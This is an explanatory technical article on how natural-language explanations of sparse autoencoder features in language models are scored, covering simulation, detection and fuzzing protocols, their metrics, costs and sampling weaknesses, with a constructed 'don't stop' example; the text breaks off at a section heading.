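# Detection, fuzzing, embedding and intervention scoring of feature explanations

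## What a feature explanation is and how it was first scored

A feature explanation is a short description, in ordinary language, of what one small component inside a language model responds to or does. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, want such descriptions because a model's raw internals are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. They find the components by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's internal activity, then ask another language model to describe them. These descriptions can be wrong, vague or incomplete, so researchers have proposed several tests for them since 2023. The tests do not always rank the same descriptions highest.

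### Features and labels

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it turns every token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each number in the list corresponds to a neuron, and most neurons don't stand for a single concept. Many fire on several unrelated kinds of text, a property called polysemanticity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) starts from the hypothesis that superposition causes polysemanticity. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the vector space, and these directions overlap.

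A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the directions. The version that Cunningham and colleagues trained takes a vector $x$ from inside the model and computes

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $f_i$ is the $i$-th row of the matrix $M$. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to minimise $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$. The first term rewards a faithful copy of $x$, and the second pushes most of the coefficients $c_i$ to zero. A feature is one of the units $i$. It fires, or is active, on a token when $c_i$ is above zero there, and $c_i$ is the strength of its activation.

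Only a few dozen features are active on an average token in the 131,000-feature autoencoders studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025). Features can also be narrow: Cunningham and colleagues found one that fires only on apostrophes, and only on some of them. Two others fire on apostrophes in different settings, such as those in "I'll" and "don't". The label "apostrophes" would fit all three features without distinguishing them.

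There are now too many of these units for people to label by hand. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4. So a language model, called the explainer, writes the labels. It receives only a set of texts on which the feature fires, with some indication of where, and has to name the pattern.

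Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) developed the method for neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL, the subject model (the model under study), and for each neuron picked the five excerpts with the highest activation on a single token. They gave these to the explainer, GPT-4, as lists of tokens, each with its activation beside it. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) noted that this format is hard to follow and takes four times as many tokens as the plain text. They tried simpler formats, including plain text with square brackets around the strongly activating tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 886. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, five of the paper's authors, who did not know which prompt had produced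 which label, rated the bracketed format's labels 4.05 out of 5 on average, against 3.49 for the original format's. With GPT-4 as explainer, the differences between prompts were negligible.

Paulo and colleagues use a format derived from the bracket format. They run the subject model and its autoencoder over 10 million tokens of web text, record where each feature fires, and show the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) 40 texts of 32 tokens each. Double angle brackets enclose the active tokens, and the activation strengths follow each text. One worked example in their prompt marks "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and gives the label "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

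The label depends a good deal on which texts the explainer reads. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues got a label about buffers, things that separate or shield, when they showed the explainer only the strongest activations. When they sampled from the whole range of activations, the label also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and it predicted the feature's behaviour better. For another feature, the wider sample made the label worse. The strongest activations gave a clear label about food and leftovers, while the full range gave a muddled one about prepositions, articles and possession. The explainer's input doesn't show whether the sample helped or hurt the label, which is one reason to score every label on texts the explainer did not see.

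### Simulation scoring

The first widely used score measures how well a label predicts a neuron's activations on fresh text. Bills and colleagues give the label and the text to another language model, the simulator, and ask it to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. They then compare the predictions with the true activations.

Cunningham and colleagues applied the same procedure to SAE features, and their version shows the steps.

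1. They take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of a web corpus, record the feature's activation on each token, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, they pass five to GPT-4, which writes the label.
3. GPT-3.5 gets the label and predicts the activation of every token in ten other fragments: five with high activations and five that they pick at random among fragments where the activation varies at all.
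4. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

In step 3, the simulator's prediction for a token is usually a fraction, because the procedure averages the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator assigns to each. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, which Bills and colleagues had used, because OpenAI's public interface returned these probabilities only for the older model.

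The correlation in step 4 is Pearson's. With $a_t$ for the true activation on token $t$, $s_t$ for the simulated one, and bars for averages over all tokens in the scoring texts,

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

The correlation runs from -1 to 1 and doesn't depend on units, so if the true activations are all 0 or 8, a simulator that predicts 4 for every 8 and 0 for every 0 still scores 1. Predicting activations on the wrong tokens lowers the score. If the true activations over four tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and the simulator predicts 0, 5, 5, 0, the correlation is 0.58.

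Cunningham and colleagues' scores for the first five features in one of their dictionaries included 0.55 for the explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", 0.19 for "legal terms and court case references", and -0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object".

Correlation was a compromise from the start. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, explain that Bills and colleagues regarded a causal test, ablation scoring, as the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the subject model runs, and measures how far the model's predictions for the next token move:

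$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{JSD}(\text{simulated},\ \text{true})]}{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{JSD}(\text{mean},\ \text{true})]}$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions, and "mean" refers to a run where the neuron holds its average value throughout. A score of 1 means the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 means they do no better than the average value. The test took too much computation for routine use, and Bills and colleagues found correlation a reasonable proxy for it.

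The half-and-half choice of fragments, known as "top-and-random", is another compromise. If all ten 64-token fragments were random, most features would not activate strongly in any of them, and the correlation would rest on noise. Cunningham and colleagues say that random text is preferable in principle, given a large enough sample, but that the mixture is more practical. The mixture also inflates the labels' scores. When they rescored with random fragments only, the scores fell significantly, as they had for Bills and colleagues, although the SAE features still beat the baselines. Some of that drop comes from the small sample.

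Even with the mixture, the vast majority of neurons scored poorly. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the announcement that went with the paper, reports that GPT-4 labelled and scored all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and that a little over 1,000 of them reached 0.8. A low score could mean that the label is bad, the simulator is weak, or the neuron has no short description.

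### What a high score can hide

High scores also have a problem, which did more to shape the later protocols. A label's recall is the share of the feature's activating texts that the label covers. Its precision is the share of the texts covered by the label on which the feature fires. A full test needs both. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) therefore audited the GPT-4 labels by requiring that a neuron that represents a concept activate on all and only the texts that refer to it.

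Simulation scoring heavily favours recall. The standard example is a neuron that Leo Gao found during the OpenAI project, which fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Gao and colleagues later reported that a label covering every "stop" still gets a high simulation score. This is because the top fragments all contain a phrase that strongly activates the neuron, and even the random fragments in the version of Cunningham and colleagues must show some activation. Any "stop" in these texts is therefore likely to be one that activates the neuron. The sample has hardly any texts where the label predicts firing but the neuron stays silent, and only those could show that the label is too broad.

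Gao and colleagues expected this failure to get worse as autoencoders grow and their features become rarer and more specific. They also judged precision extremely expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the simulator. Simulation produces a number for every token, so each additional text is expensive. The later protocols are several times cheaper, largely because they require less output.

### The label as a classifier

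Paulo and colleagues propose requiring only that a label distinguish activating contexts from non-activating ones. A context is a short text, and it is activating if the feature fires on at least one of its tokens. This treats the label as a binary classifier, which a language model called the scorer applies.

Their main argument is that features are sparse. Because a feature is zero almost everywhere, a crude predictor that outputs its average non-zero activation where the feature should fire, and zero elsewhere, could already capture most of the variance. The effort of simulation goes into predicting the remaining variance.

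A little algebra shows when this holds. Let a feature fire on a fraction $p$ of tokens, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ when it fires. Its total variance is $p\sigma^2 + p(1-p)\mu^2$. A perfect on/off predictor accounts for the second term, so its share is

$$\frac{(1-p)\mu^2}{(1-p)\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

For a rare feature, $1-p$ is nearly 1. If the activations are fairly even, with $\sigma$ half of $\mu$, the on/off predictor captures 80% of the variance. If $\sigma$ equals $\mu$, it captures half, and it captures less than that for a feature with many faint activations and a few very large ones. Sparsity helps, but the claim also requires that activations not vary too much in strength.

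The second part of the argument does not depend on variance. Paulo and colleagues estimate that activating contexts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for a feature, yet conventional simulation scoring tests labels on little else. A label that does not distinguish activating contexts from the rest has not identified the feature, however well it predicts the strength of activation within them.

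A yes/no test gives a label no credit for predicting which activations are strong, and it can mislead when features are dense. Gao and colleagues ran into the second problem with precision and recall. Some features in their small autoencoders fired on a very large share of tokens, and these scored as easy to explain because a yes/no measure is easy to satisfy when the answer is nearly always yes.

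The classifier view has nonetheless become common. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes how SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), has a language model write a label and then predict which held-out sequences activate the feature. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Delphi, the software library that Paulo and colleagues released, the current standard for labelling SAE features.

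### Three measures

A classifier needs a metric, and a poorly chosen one can make the test worthless. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and Yan (2025) ran two simple sanity checks on many existing metrics and found that many common ones gave the same score after massive changes to the labels.

SAEBench scores explanations by plain accuracy, the share of correct verdicts. This measure is misleading when one class outnumbers the other. In an early version of the classifier approach, EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, tested each label on 50 activating and 20 non-activating texts. A scorer that answered "yes" to everything would get 50 of 70 right, or 71%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of positives accepted and the share of negatives rejected. The same scorer gets 1 on the positives and 0 on the negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the level expected by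 chance.

Some protocols give each text a graded score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The usual measure for these is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. For example, if the positives are two activating texts with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the negatives are two non-activating texts with scores of 0.6 and 0.1, then three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order. Only the pair 0.4 and 0.6 is wrong, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is again 0.5, and AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold for "yes".

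Spearman correlation can be used to compare two scoring methods even though a 0.7 from one need not mean the same as a 0.7 from the other, because it uses only the rankings. It ranges from -1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. If one method ranks four labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.8.

### A constructed example

The "don't stop" neuron suggests a small test case for comparing the protocols. EleutherAI illustrated how labels fail with a variant of it, a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The eight contexts below are invented for illustration.

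| The feature fires (on "stop") | The feature is silent |
|---|---|
| Please don't stop the music now | The bus stop is around the corner |
| They won't stop asking for money | She told him to stop shouting |
| I don't stop for strangers | We don't eat meat on Fridays |
| The rain won't stop until Monday | The committee approved the budget |

The silent contexts differ in how close they come to the feature. Two contain "stop" with no negation in front of it, one contains "don't" and no "stop", and one has neither. Three rival labels compete to describe the feature:

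- Label A: the word "stop".
- Label B: "stop" after "don't".
- Label C: "stop" after "don't" or "won't".

Label A is too broad, like the label that passed simulation scoring for the real neuron. Label B is too narrow because it leaves out the "won't" cases. Label C exactly matches EleutherAI's definition of the feature.

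## Detection scoring: which texts activate the feature

Detection is the most direct way to use a label as a classifier. The scorer takes the label and a few short texts and predicts, for each text, whether the feature fires anywhere in it. It doesn't have to identify which token makes the feature fire.

### The protocol

Paulo and colleagues test each label on 200 contexts of 32 tokens, 100 activating and 100 non-activating. For the activating contexts, they sort the feature's activations by strength, split them into deciles and take ten contexts from each. The non-activating contexts are chosen at random.

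Labels written from the strongest activations alone are better at ruling out texts that don't activate the feature, but they miss more of the texts in the lower deciles. For the feature about buffers, the label from the strongest activations scored 0.74 on detection, and the label from the whole range scored 0.93. For the feature about food, the label from the strongest activations did better, scoring 0.89 against 0.54. It is unclear whether a label should cover the weakest activations at all. EleutherAI noted that these tend to be less related to the concept the feature seems to represent, especially in smaller autoencoders, so a label can lose points for leaving out what may be noise.

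Some features fire too rarely to fill ten deciles. Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens, and about 30% of the features in a layer of its 131,000-feature autoencoder fired no more than 200 times, while 15% never fired. This is partly because they used sequences of 256 tokens. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoder, only 5% never fired.

The scorer gets five contexts at a time, in shuffled order. The prompt tells it that it is a meticulous linguistics researcher and will receive a feature of text, such as male pronouns or negative sentiment, followed by several examples. It must return only a Python list, with a 1 for each example that has the feature and a 0 for each that doesn't. The prompt words the condition for a 0 as "if the tokens are mislabeled", which makes sense only for the fuzzing prompt, where some tokens are marked.

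The instructions include a few worked examples. In one, the label describes words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end, and the correct answer is [1,0,0,0,1]. That answer accepts a text about a tight end and another about tackles and guards, but rejects one about a defensive end. The label doesn't justify this distinction, since a defensive end is as much a football position as a tackle or guard, so the example is slightly confusing about how literally the scorer should read a label.

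Let $t$ be the share of activating contexts that the scorer accepts, and $f$ the share of non-activating contexts that it wrongly accepts. The score is then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{t + (1 - f)}{2}$$

With 100 contexts of each kind, this is the same as plain accuracy. Some later work reports AUROC instead. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for instance, keeps the same prompt but computes the area under the curve. If the verdicts are only 0s and 1s, this changes nothing. Many positive-negative pairs are then tied, and counting each tie as half gives

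$$t(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[tf + (1-t)(1-f)\big] = \frac{1 + t - f}{2}$$

which is balanced accuracy again. AUROC carries extra information only if the scorer gives graded answers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gets these by asking a yes/no question about each text and taking the log odds of "yes" over "no" from the scorer's token probabilities.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that the current version of Delphi resets its random seed before drawing the explainer's examples and again before drawing the test examples, so 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature also appear in the explainer's input. The effect on the score is probably small. If a scorer accepts all 10 repeated texts and 70% of the 40 new ones, it accepts 76% overall, which adds 0.03 to balanced accuracy.

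Paulo and colleagues point out that detection is more forgiving than simulation, because a label can score well by describing the right kind of text even if it is wrong about which token activates the feature. This is one reason the two scores agree only moderately.

### Cost

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 contexts each, with either Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer.

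| Method | Input tokens per feature (cacheable part) | Output tokens per feature | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 (11,900) | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 (14,200) | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 (87,500) | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 (451,000) | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

All-at-once simulation needs the simulator's probabilities for its prompt tokens. Providers of the leading closed models don't expose these, so those models have to generate the predictions token by token, which costs about 30 times as much as detection. Even the all-at-once method costs six times as much as detection.

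The real difference in cost may be larger. Llama and Claude give similar distributions of detection scores for the same labels, but Claude gives higher simulation scores than Llama. Paulo and colleagues therefore think it fairer to compare detection by Llama with simulation by Claude. On that comparison, detection is more than 50 times cheaper than all-at-once simulation. The saving doesn't extend to every scorer, since smaller ones give lower detection scores.

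Scoring 100 contexts by detection takes 20 prompts of five contexts each. Each prompt has about 850 input tokens, for a total of about 17,000, but the contexts account for only 3,200 of these. Most of the rest are instructions and worked examples, which every prompt repeats. Token use grows in proportion to the number of contexts, so scoring the full set of 200 takes twice as many tokens.

### The three "stop" labels

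The constructed example shows what the score rewards. Suppose an ideal reader applies each label literally to the eight contexts.

| Label | Activating contexts accepted | Silent contexts rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the word "stop" | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.75 |
| B: "stop" after "don't" | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.75 |
| C: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 |

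Labels A and B tie because balanced accuracy weights the two kinds of error equally. Only the correct label gets a perfect score, so on these contexts detection separates it from the other labels, which simulation scoring failed to do for the real "don't stop" neuron.

This result depends on the two silent contexts that contain "stop". If we replace them with random texts, such as one about a football transfer and one about a recipe, the ideal reader rejects all four silent contexts under label A. Label A's score rises to 1.0, the same as label C's, while label B's stays at 0.75. The test now ranks label A, which is too broad, above label B, which is too narrow, and can't distinguish label A from label C, which is correct.

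The second version is closer to what the protocol does in practice. If one 32-token text in 300 contains "stop", three samples of 100 random negatives will contain on average one text that could expose label A. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, noting that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so random non-activating contexts are very diverse and seldom contain the token. Such contexts can't show whether a feature fires on a token everywhere or only in certain surroundings.

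In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) group detection with the measures that resemble recall. They expect slightly broad labels to score high on detection and overly narrow ones to score low.

### Harder negatives

One remedy is to choose negatives that a broad label would wrongly include. In the first version of its protocol, EleutherAI proposed taking them from texts that activate neighbouring features. Each feature has a decoder direction, the vector that the autoencoder adds to its output when the feature is active, and two features whose directions have a high cosine similarity often respond to related texts. The idea came from feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces a smaller one's single broad feature with several narrow ones. For the "stop" feature, a neighbour might fire on bus stops or on orders to stop, and using its texts as negatives would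 bring label A's score back down to 0.75.

Neighbouring features often fire together, so a text that activates the neighbour may also activate the original feature, which would make it a mislabelled negative. EleutherAI had not fully dealt with this problem and left its results to an appendix. Paulo and colleagues still described the method as a potential approach and said that the choice of non-activating examples needs more work.

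*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* builds a test set for each feature from up to 50 activating examples, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 harder negatives, on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction fires. Two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each write labels and test the other's. The examples used to write labels come from a separate set of articles from those used to test them.

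Another approach, generation scoring, has a language model write the texts. EleutherAI gave a model the label, asked for ten texts that should activate the feature, and counted how many did. A broad label scores badly, since most sentences that a model writes to illustrate "the word 'stop'" would not activate the feature. A significant fraction of the labels produced no activating texts, although this may partly reflect the quality of the model that wrote the texts. Generation scoring has the opposite weakness to detection, because it can miss that a label is too narrow. If the model writes only "don't stop" sentences, the test won't show that label B leaves out "won't". EleutherAI also considered asking a model for near misses, texts that almost contain the concept, but judged that models are not good at producing them consistently.

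Harder negatives help a detection score show when a label is too broad, but they also make scores harder to compare. A feature with close neighbours in the autoencoder gets a harder test than an isolated one, so a difference between their scores doesn't necessarily mean that one label is worse.

### Rare features and precision

Random negatives have the advantage of representing the texts someone would encounter when using the label to predict where the feature fires. But 100 of them are far too few to measure how accurate those predictions would be.

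Suppose the scorer accepts 90% of the activating contexts and 5% of the non-activating ones. Balanced accuracy is 0.925, an excellent score. Suppose also that the feature is active in 0.1% of texts. Among a million texts, 1,000 activate the feature, and the scorer accepts 900 of them. It also accepts 5% of the other 999,000, which is 49,950. Of the 50,850 texts it accepts, fewer than 2% activate the feature. In general, for a feature that is active in a share $p$ of texts,

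$$\text{precision} = \frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}$$

and a small $p$ lets the second term in the denominator dominate. At 0.01%, the upper limit that Paulo and colleagues give for activating contexts, the same scorer would have a precision of 0.2%.

If a feature activates on 0.1% of texts, the scorer can reach 50% precision only by accepting no more than about one in 1,100 of the texts that don't activate it. A sample of 100 such texts is too small to detect an error rate that low. Even if the scorer rejects all 100, its true rate of false acceptance could be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level, which would leave precision at only about 3%. Testing on 10,000 random contexts would help, but at Llama's prices it would raise the cost of scoring 100,000 features from $588 to nearly $59,000.

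How much this matters depends on how the label is used. Monitoring a model and raising an alarm whenever a label applies requires precision at the real base rate. The absolute figure matters less when choosing between two labels for the same feature, and some of the 5% may be scorer errors that would affect both labels alike. But the difference in score between a good label and one twice as broad as it should be also almost vanishes.

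### Two sanity checks on the measure

Oikarinen and Yan turned this last problem into two tests, which both start from the list of inputs to which a correct label applies. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the inputs, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. A measure passes if its score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, more than 90% of the time in every version of the tests.

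The tests covered real units in vision and language models, and simulated units that match a concept perfectly and fire at various frequencies. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the score dropped, first for real units and then for simulated ones.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 / 100 | 53.7 / 60.0 | No |
| AUROC | 95.0 / 100 | 59.2 / 60.0 | No |
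| Accuracy | 23.8 / 60.0 | 70.4 / 69.7 | No |
| Recall | 98.7 / 100 | 0 / 0 | No |
| Precision | 45.7 / 0 | 99.8 / 100 | No |
| F1 | 93.7 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 | Yes |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8 / 100 | 60.3 / 43.6 | No |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Three more of the 18 measures pass: intersection over union (the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in either), cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

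Balanced accuracy fails because of rare features, and the algebra is short. A label that covers twice as many inputs as it should still accepts every activating input, so $t = 1$. Its false acceptances are as numerous as the activating inputs, so $f = p/(1-p)$, and its balanced accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{p}{2(1-p)}$$

If a label selects every text that activates the feature and an equal number that don't, balanced accuracy is 0.94 for a feature active in 10% of inputs. For a feature active in 0.1% of inputs, it is 0.9995, and the drop from 1 is smaller than the test's threshold. A label that selects only half of the activating texts, and no others, lowers the true positive rate $t$ to 0.5 and balanced accuracy to 0.75 at any frequency. For rare features, balanced accuracy therefore falls sharply when a label is too narrow but hardly changes when it is too broad. F1 falls to 0.67 in both cases.

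Reporting F1 is not enough for detection scoring, because the score also depends on how the test set is sampled. On a test set with 100 activating and 100 random silent contexts, a label that matches twice as many contexts as the feature activates on has a precision of about 0.999 and an F1 close to 1, because the sample replaces the real base rate with one half. Sampling affects correlation too, which passes on the full data in the table but fails on a top-and-random sample. Either the measure and the sample must both reflect how rare the feature is, or the negatives must be hard enough to show that the label is too broad.

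Oikarinen and Yan got essentially the same results when they replaced the random additions with real superclasses of the concepts, which cover related inputs. Balanced accuracy did better in a second experiment, which used units whose true concept was known, such as the output neurons of a classifier. The experiment tested how well each measure ranked correct pairs of unit and label above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is near 0, balanced accuracy scored 0.80, F1 0.81 and correlation 0.88. Balanced accuracy seems adequate for rejecting labels that are simply wrong, which is easier than rejecting labels that are too broad.

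### Versions in current use

*SAEBench* (2025) uses a much smaller test set. For each of 1,000 features, GPT-4o mini judges 14 sequences: ten random ones, the two with the highest activations, and two sampled in proportion to their activation. Chen's audit describes the sequences as 21-token windows, usually centred on the strongest activation. The judge receives them without marks, so it can't exploit the regular placement of marks that Chen found in some fuzzing data.

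A judge that always answers "no" gets about 71% on the benchmark's plain accuracy, because ten of the 14 sequences are negatives. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average of 0.839 for a widely used Gemma 2 2B autoencoder, or about 11.75 correct answers out of 14, with little variation between runs. Balanced accuracy would be 0.72 if the judge rejected all ten negatives and recognised only 1.75 of the four activating sequences, but 0.89 if it recognised all four and made all its errors on the negatives. The published average doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

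With 14 sequences, a single feature's score can move only in steps of 0.07. That resolution is tolerable for an average over 1,000 features but poor for ranking individual labels. Even using averages, researchers have struggled to find statistically significant differences between autoencoder designs with this kind of evaluation, as the *SAEBench* paper notes.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use a version with longer texts. They train autoencoders on the average activation of a whole span of text, so a 32-token window would be a poor fit for their features. The judge sees eight complete contexts of 128 tokens for each of 1,000 features, four active and four inactive. The score for a feature is the harmonic mean of the share of active contexts matched, $r^+$, and the share of inactive contexts rejected, $r^-$:

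$$I = \frac{2r^+r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

with $I = 0$ if both shares are zero. A label that the judge accepts for every context gets 0 on this measure, against 0.5 for balanced accuracy. Labels A and B for the "stop" feature each get 0.67 instead of 0.75. The harmonic mean lowers the score of lopsided labels, but it doesn't solve the problem of easy negatives, because label A still gets 1 if none of the inactive contexts contains "stop".

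### What counts as a good score

Paulo and colleagues report median detection scores for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B and for two controls. These scores give a sense of the scale.

| Labels tested | Median | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.58 |
| Labels for a randomly initialised autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.59 |
| Labels for the trained autoencoder, web text | 0.74 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
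| Labels for the trained autoencoder, text closer to its training data | 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.85 |

The medians are well apart, but the distributions overlap. A quarter of the random labels score above 0.58, and a quarter of the real ones score below 0.63 on web text. If the scorer guessed at random on 200 contexts, half of its scores would fall between about 0.48 and 0.52. Scores for random labels vary more than that, so a wrong label can evidently fit a feature's texts a little by accident. An individual score around 0.6 is therefore weak evidence for a label.

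In the same experiments, larger autoencoders scored higher than smaller ones, and both scored much higher than neurons. Part of the difference between sizes may come from the test. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, suggest that features become more specific as autoencoders grow, which makes the classification easier.

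Their main experiment is a control of a different kind. Paulo and colleagues' control was an untrained autoencoder on a trained language model. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders properly, but on language models that had learned little or nothing. They used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the originals;
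- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place (the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back);
- the model as it was at the start of training;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the vector for each token, so that a word never looks the same twice.

The last version is the control that should score at chance. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens with 32 features active at a time, sampled 100 features from each, and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score the labels. Their main results use fuzzing, and the detection curves are in an appendix. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing curves of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The randomised versions scored relatively low for the smallest models, but the gap between them and the trained versions narrowed as the models grew.

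Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens, and found that the features of randomised models tended to fire on just one token or a few. A label such as "the word 'stop'" may describe such a feature perfectly, so its high score may be correct. In the trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues suggest that random models might score highly because language already has a sparse structure that a random network preserves, or because the network adds to that structure, but they don't decide between the two.

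An untrained autoencoder scores near chance, so a high average score is evidence that training has found directions that match something in the text. But because those directions can come from the words alone, a high average does not show that the language model has learned anything.

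## Fuzzing: judging whether the marked tokens fit the label

Detection doesn't check which token a label points to. Suppose the constructed "stop" feature has a fourth label, D, which reads "'don't' or 'won't' when 'stop' comes next". An ideal reader using label D picks out exactly the four activating contexts, so D gets a detection score of 1.0, the same as the correct label C. But the feature fires on "stop", and label D places the activation on the word before it.

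Fuzzing can catch this mistake. The scorer sees each text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. With the marks on "stop", a scorer using label D rejects all four activating contexts, and the score falls to 0.5.

### The task

The name comes from software testing, where fuzzing means feeding a program random or malformed input to find where it breaks. EleutherAI, which proposed the method in July 2024, expected it to expose specific weaknesses in a label in the same way. Fuzzing is closer to simulation than detection is, because the scorer has to consider individual tokens. But the scorer gives only one verdict per text, so fuzzing takes little more compute than detection.

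Paulo and colleagues' prompt starts like the detection prompt. The scorer is then told that double angle brackets enclose the parts of each text that strongly represent the feature, and that some texts might be mislabelled. It has to decide whether every marked token is correct, so a single wrong mark makes the whole text a 0. As in detection, the texts come in batches of five and the score is balanced accuracy.

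One of the worked examples reuses the label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position", and gives [1,0,0,1,1] as the correct answer. Both rejected texts are about football, but their marks fall on words such as "about", "men" and "to the". In one accepted text the marks fall on "running backs" and the "end" of "Defensive end", and in another they fall on "line", "tackle" and "guard". None of these words refers to a tight end, so a scorer that follows the example will apply labels rather loosely.

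Fuzzing scores are close to detection scores. On the 131,000-feature autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, the median fuzzing score was 0.76, against 0.51 for random labels and 0.55 for labels of an untrained autoencoder. With a smaller scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, the median was 0.70. The fuzzing results were also consistent with those from detection for the two features whose labels depended on the explainer's sample. For the feature about buffers, the label from the whole range of activations scored 0.95 and the label from the strongest activations scored 0.80. For the feature about food, the whole-range label scored 0.57 and the strongest-activation label scored 0.89.

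Of the text-based scores that Paulo and colleagues tested, fuzzing agreed best with simulation and with human ratings.

### Where the wrong marks go

In a positive example, the marks are on tokens where the feature fires. A negative example has marks on the wrong tokens, and researchers have placed these marks in two kinds of text.

EleutherAI's 2024 version of fuzzing made its incorrect examples from activating texts. For each decile of activation strength, it drew seven activating contexts, marked the correct tokens in five, and marked tokens on which the feature did not activate in the other two. That gave 50 correct and 20 incorrect examples per feature. The number of tokens marked in each incorrect example equalled the average number marked across all examples.

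The feature fires somewhere in each of these texts, so the scorer can't use a text's subject to reject a negative. It has to work out from the label where in the text the feature fires. A label that only names a subject, such as "texts about food", is little help here.

The later pipeline puts the wrong marks in non-activating contexts. Neuronpedia, a website for looking up SAE features with their labels and scores, describes this version, which uses the same mix of 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts as detection. The pipeline marks random tokens in the non-activating contexts, in the same proportion as tokens are marked in the activating ones.

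When the negatives are random texts, the scorer can reject one either because the marked words don't fit the label or because the whole text is unrelated to it. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on URLs with query parameters. The scorer gets either marked links, which it accepts, or marked text that isn't a link, which it rejects, so it doesn't need to identify which part of the link the feature fires on. The label "texts about food" would also score well, because random negatives are seldom about food.

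The football example in the prompt, which marks the wrong tokens in texts about football, is therefore harder than most of the negatives the scorer then judges.

### The "stop" labels again

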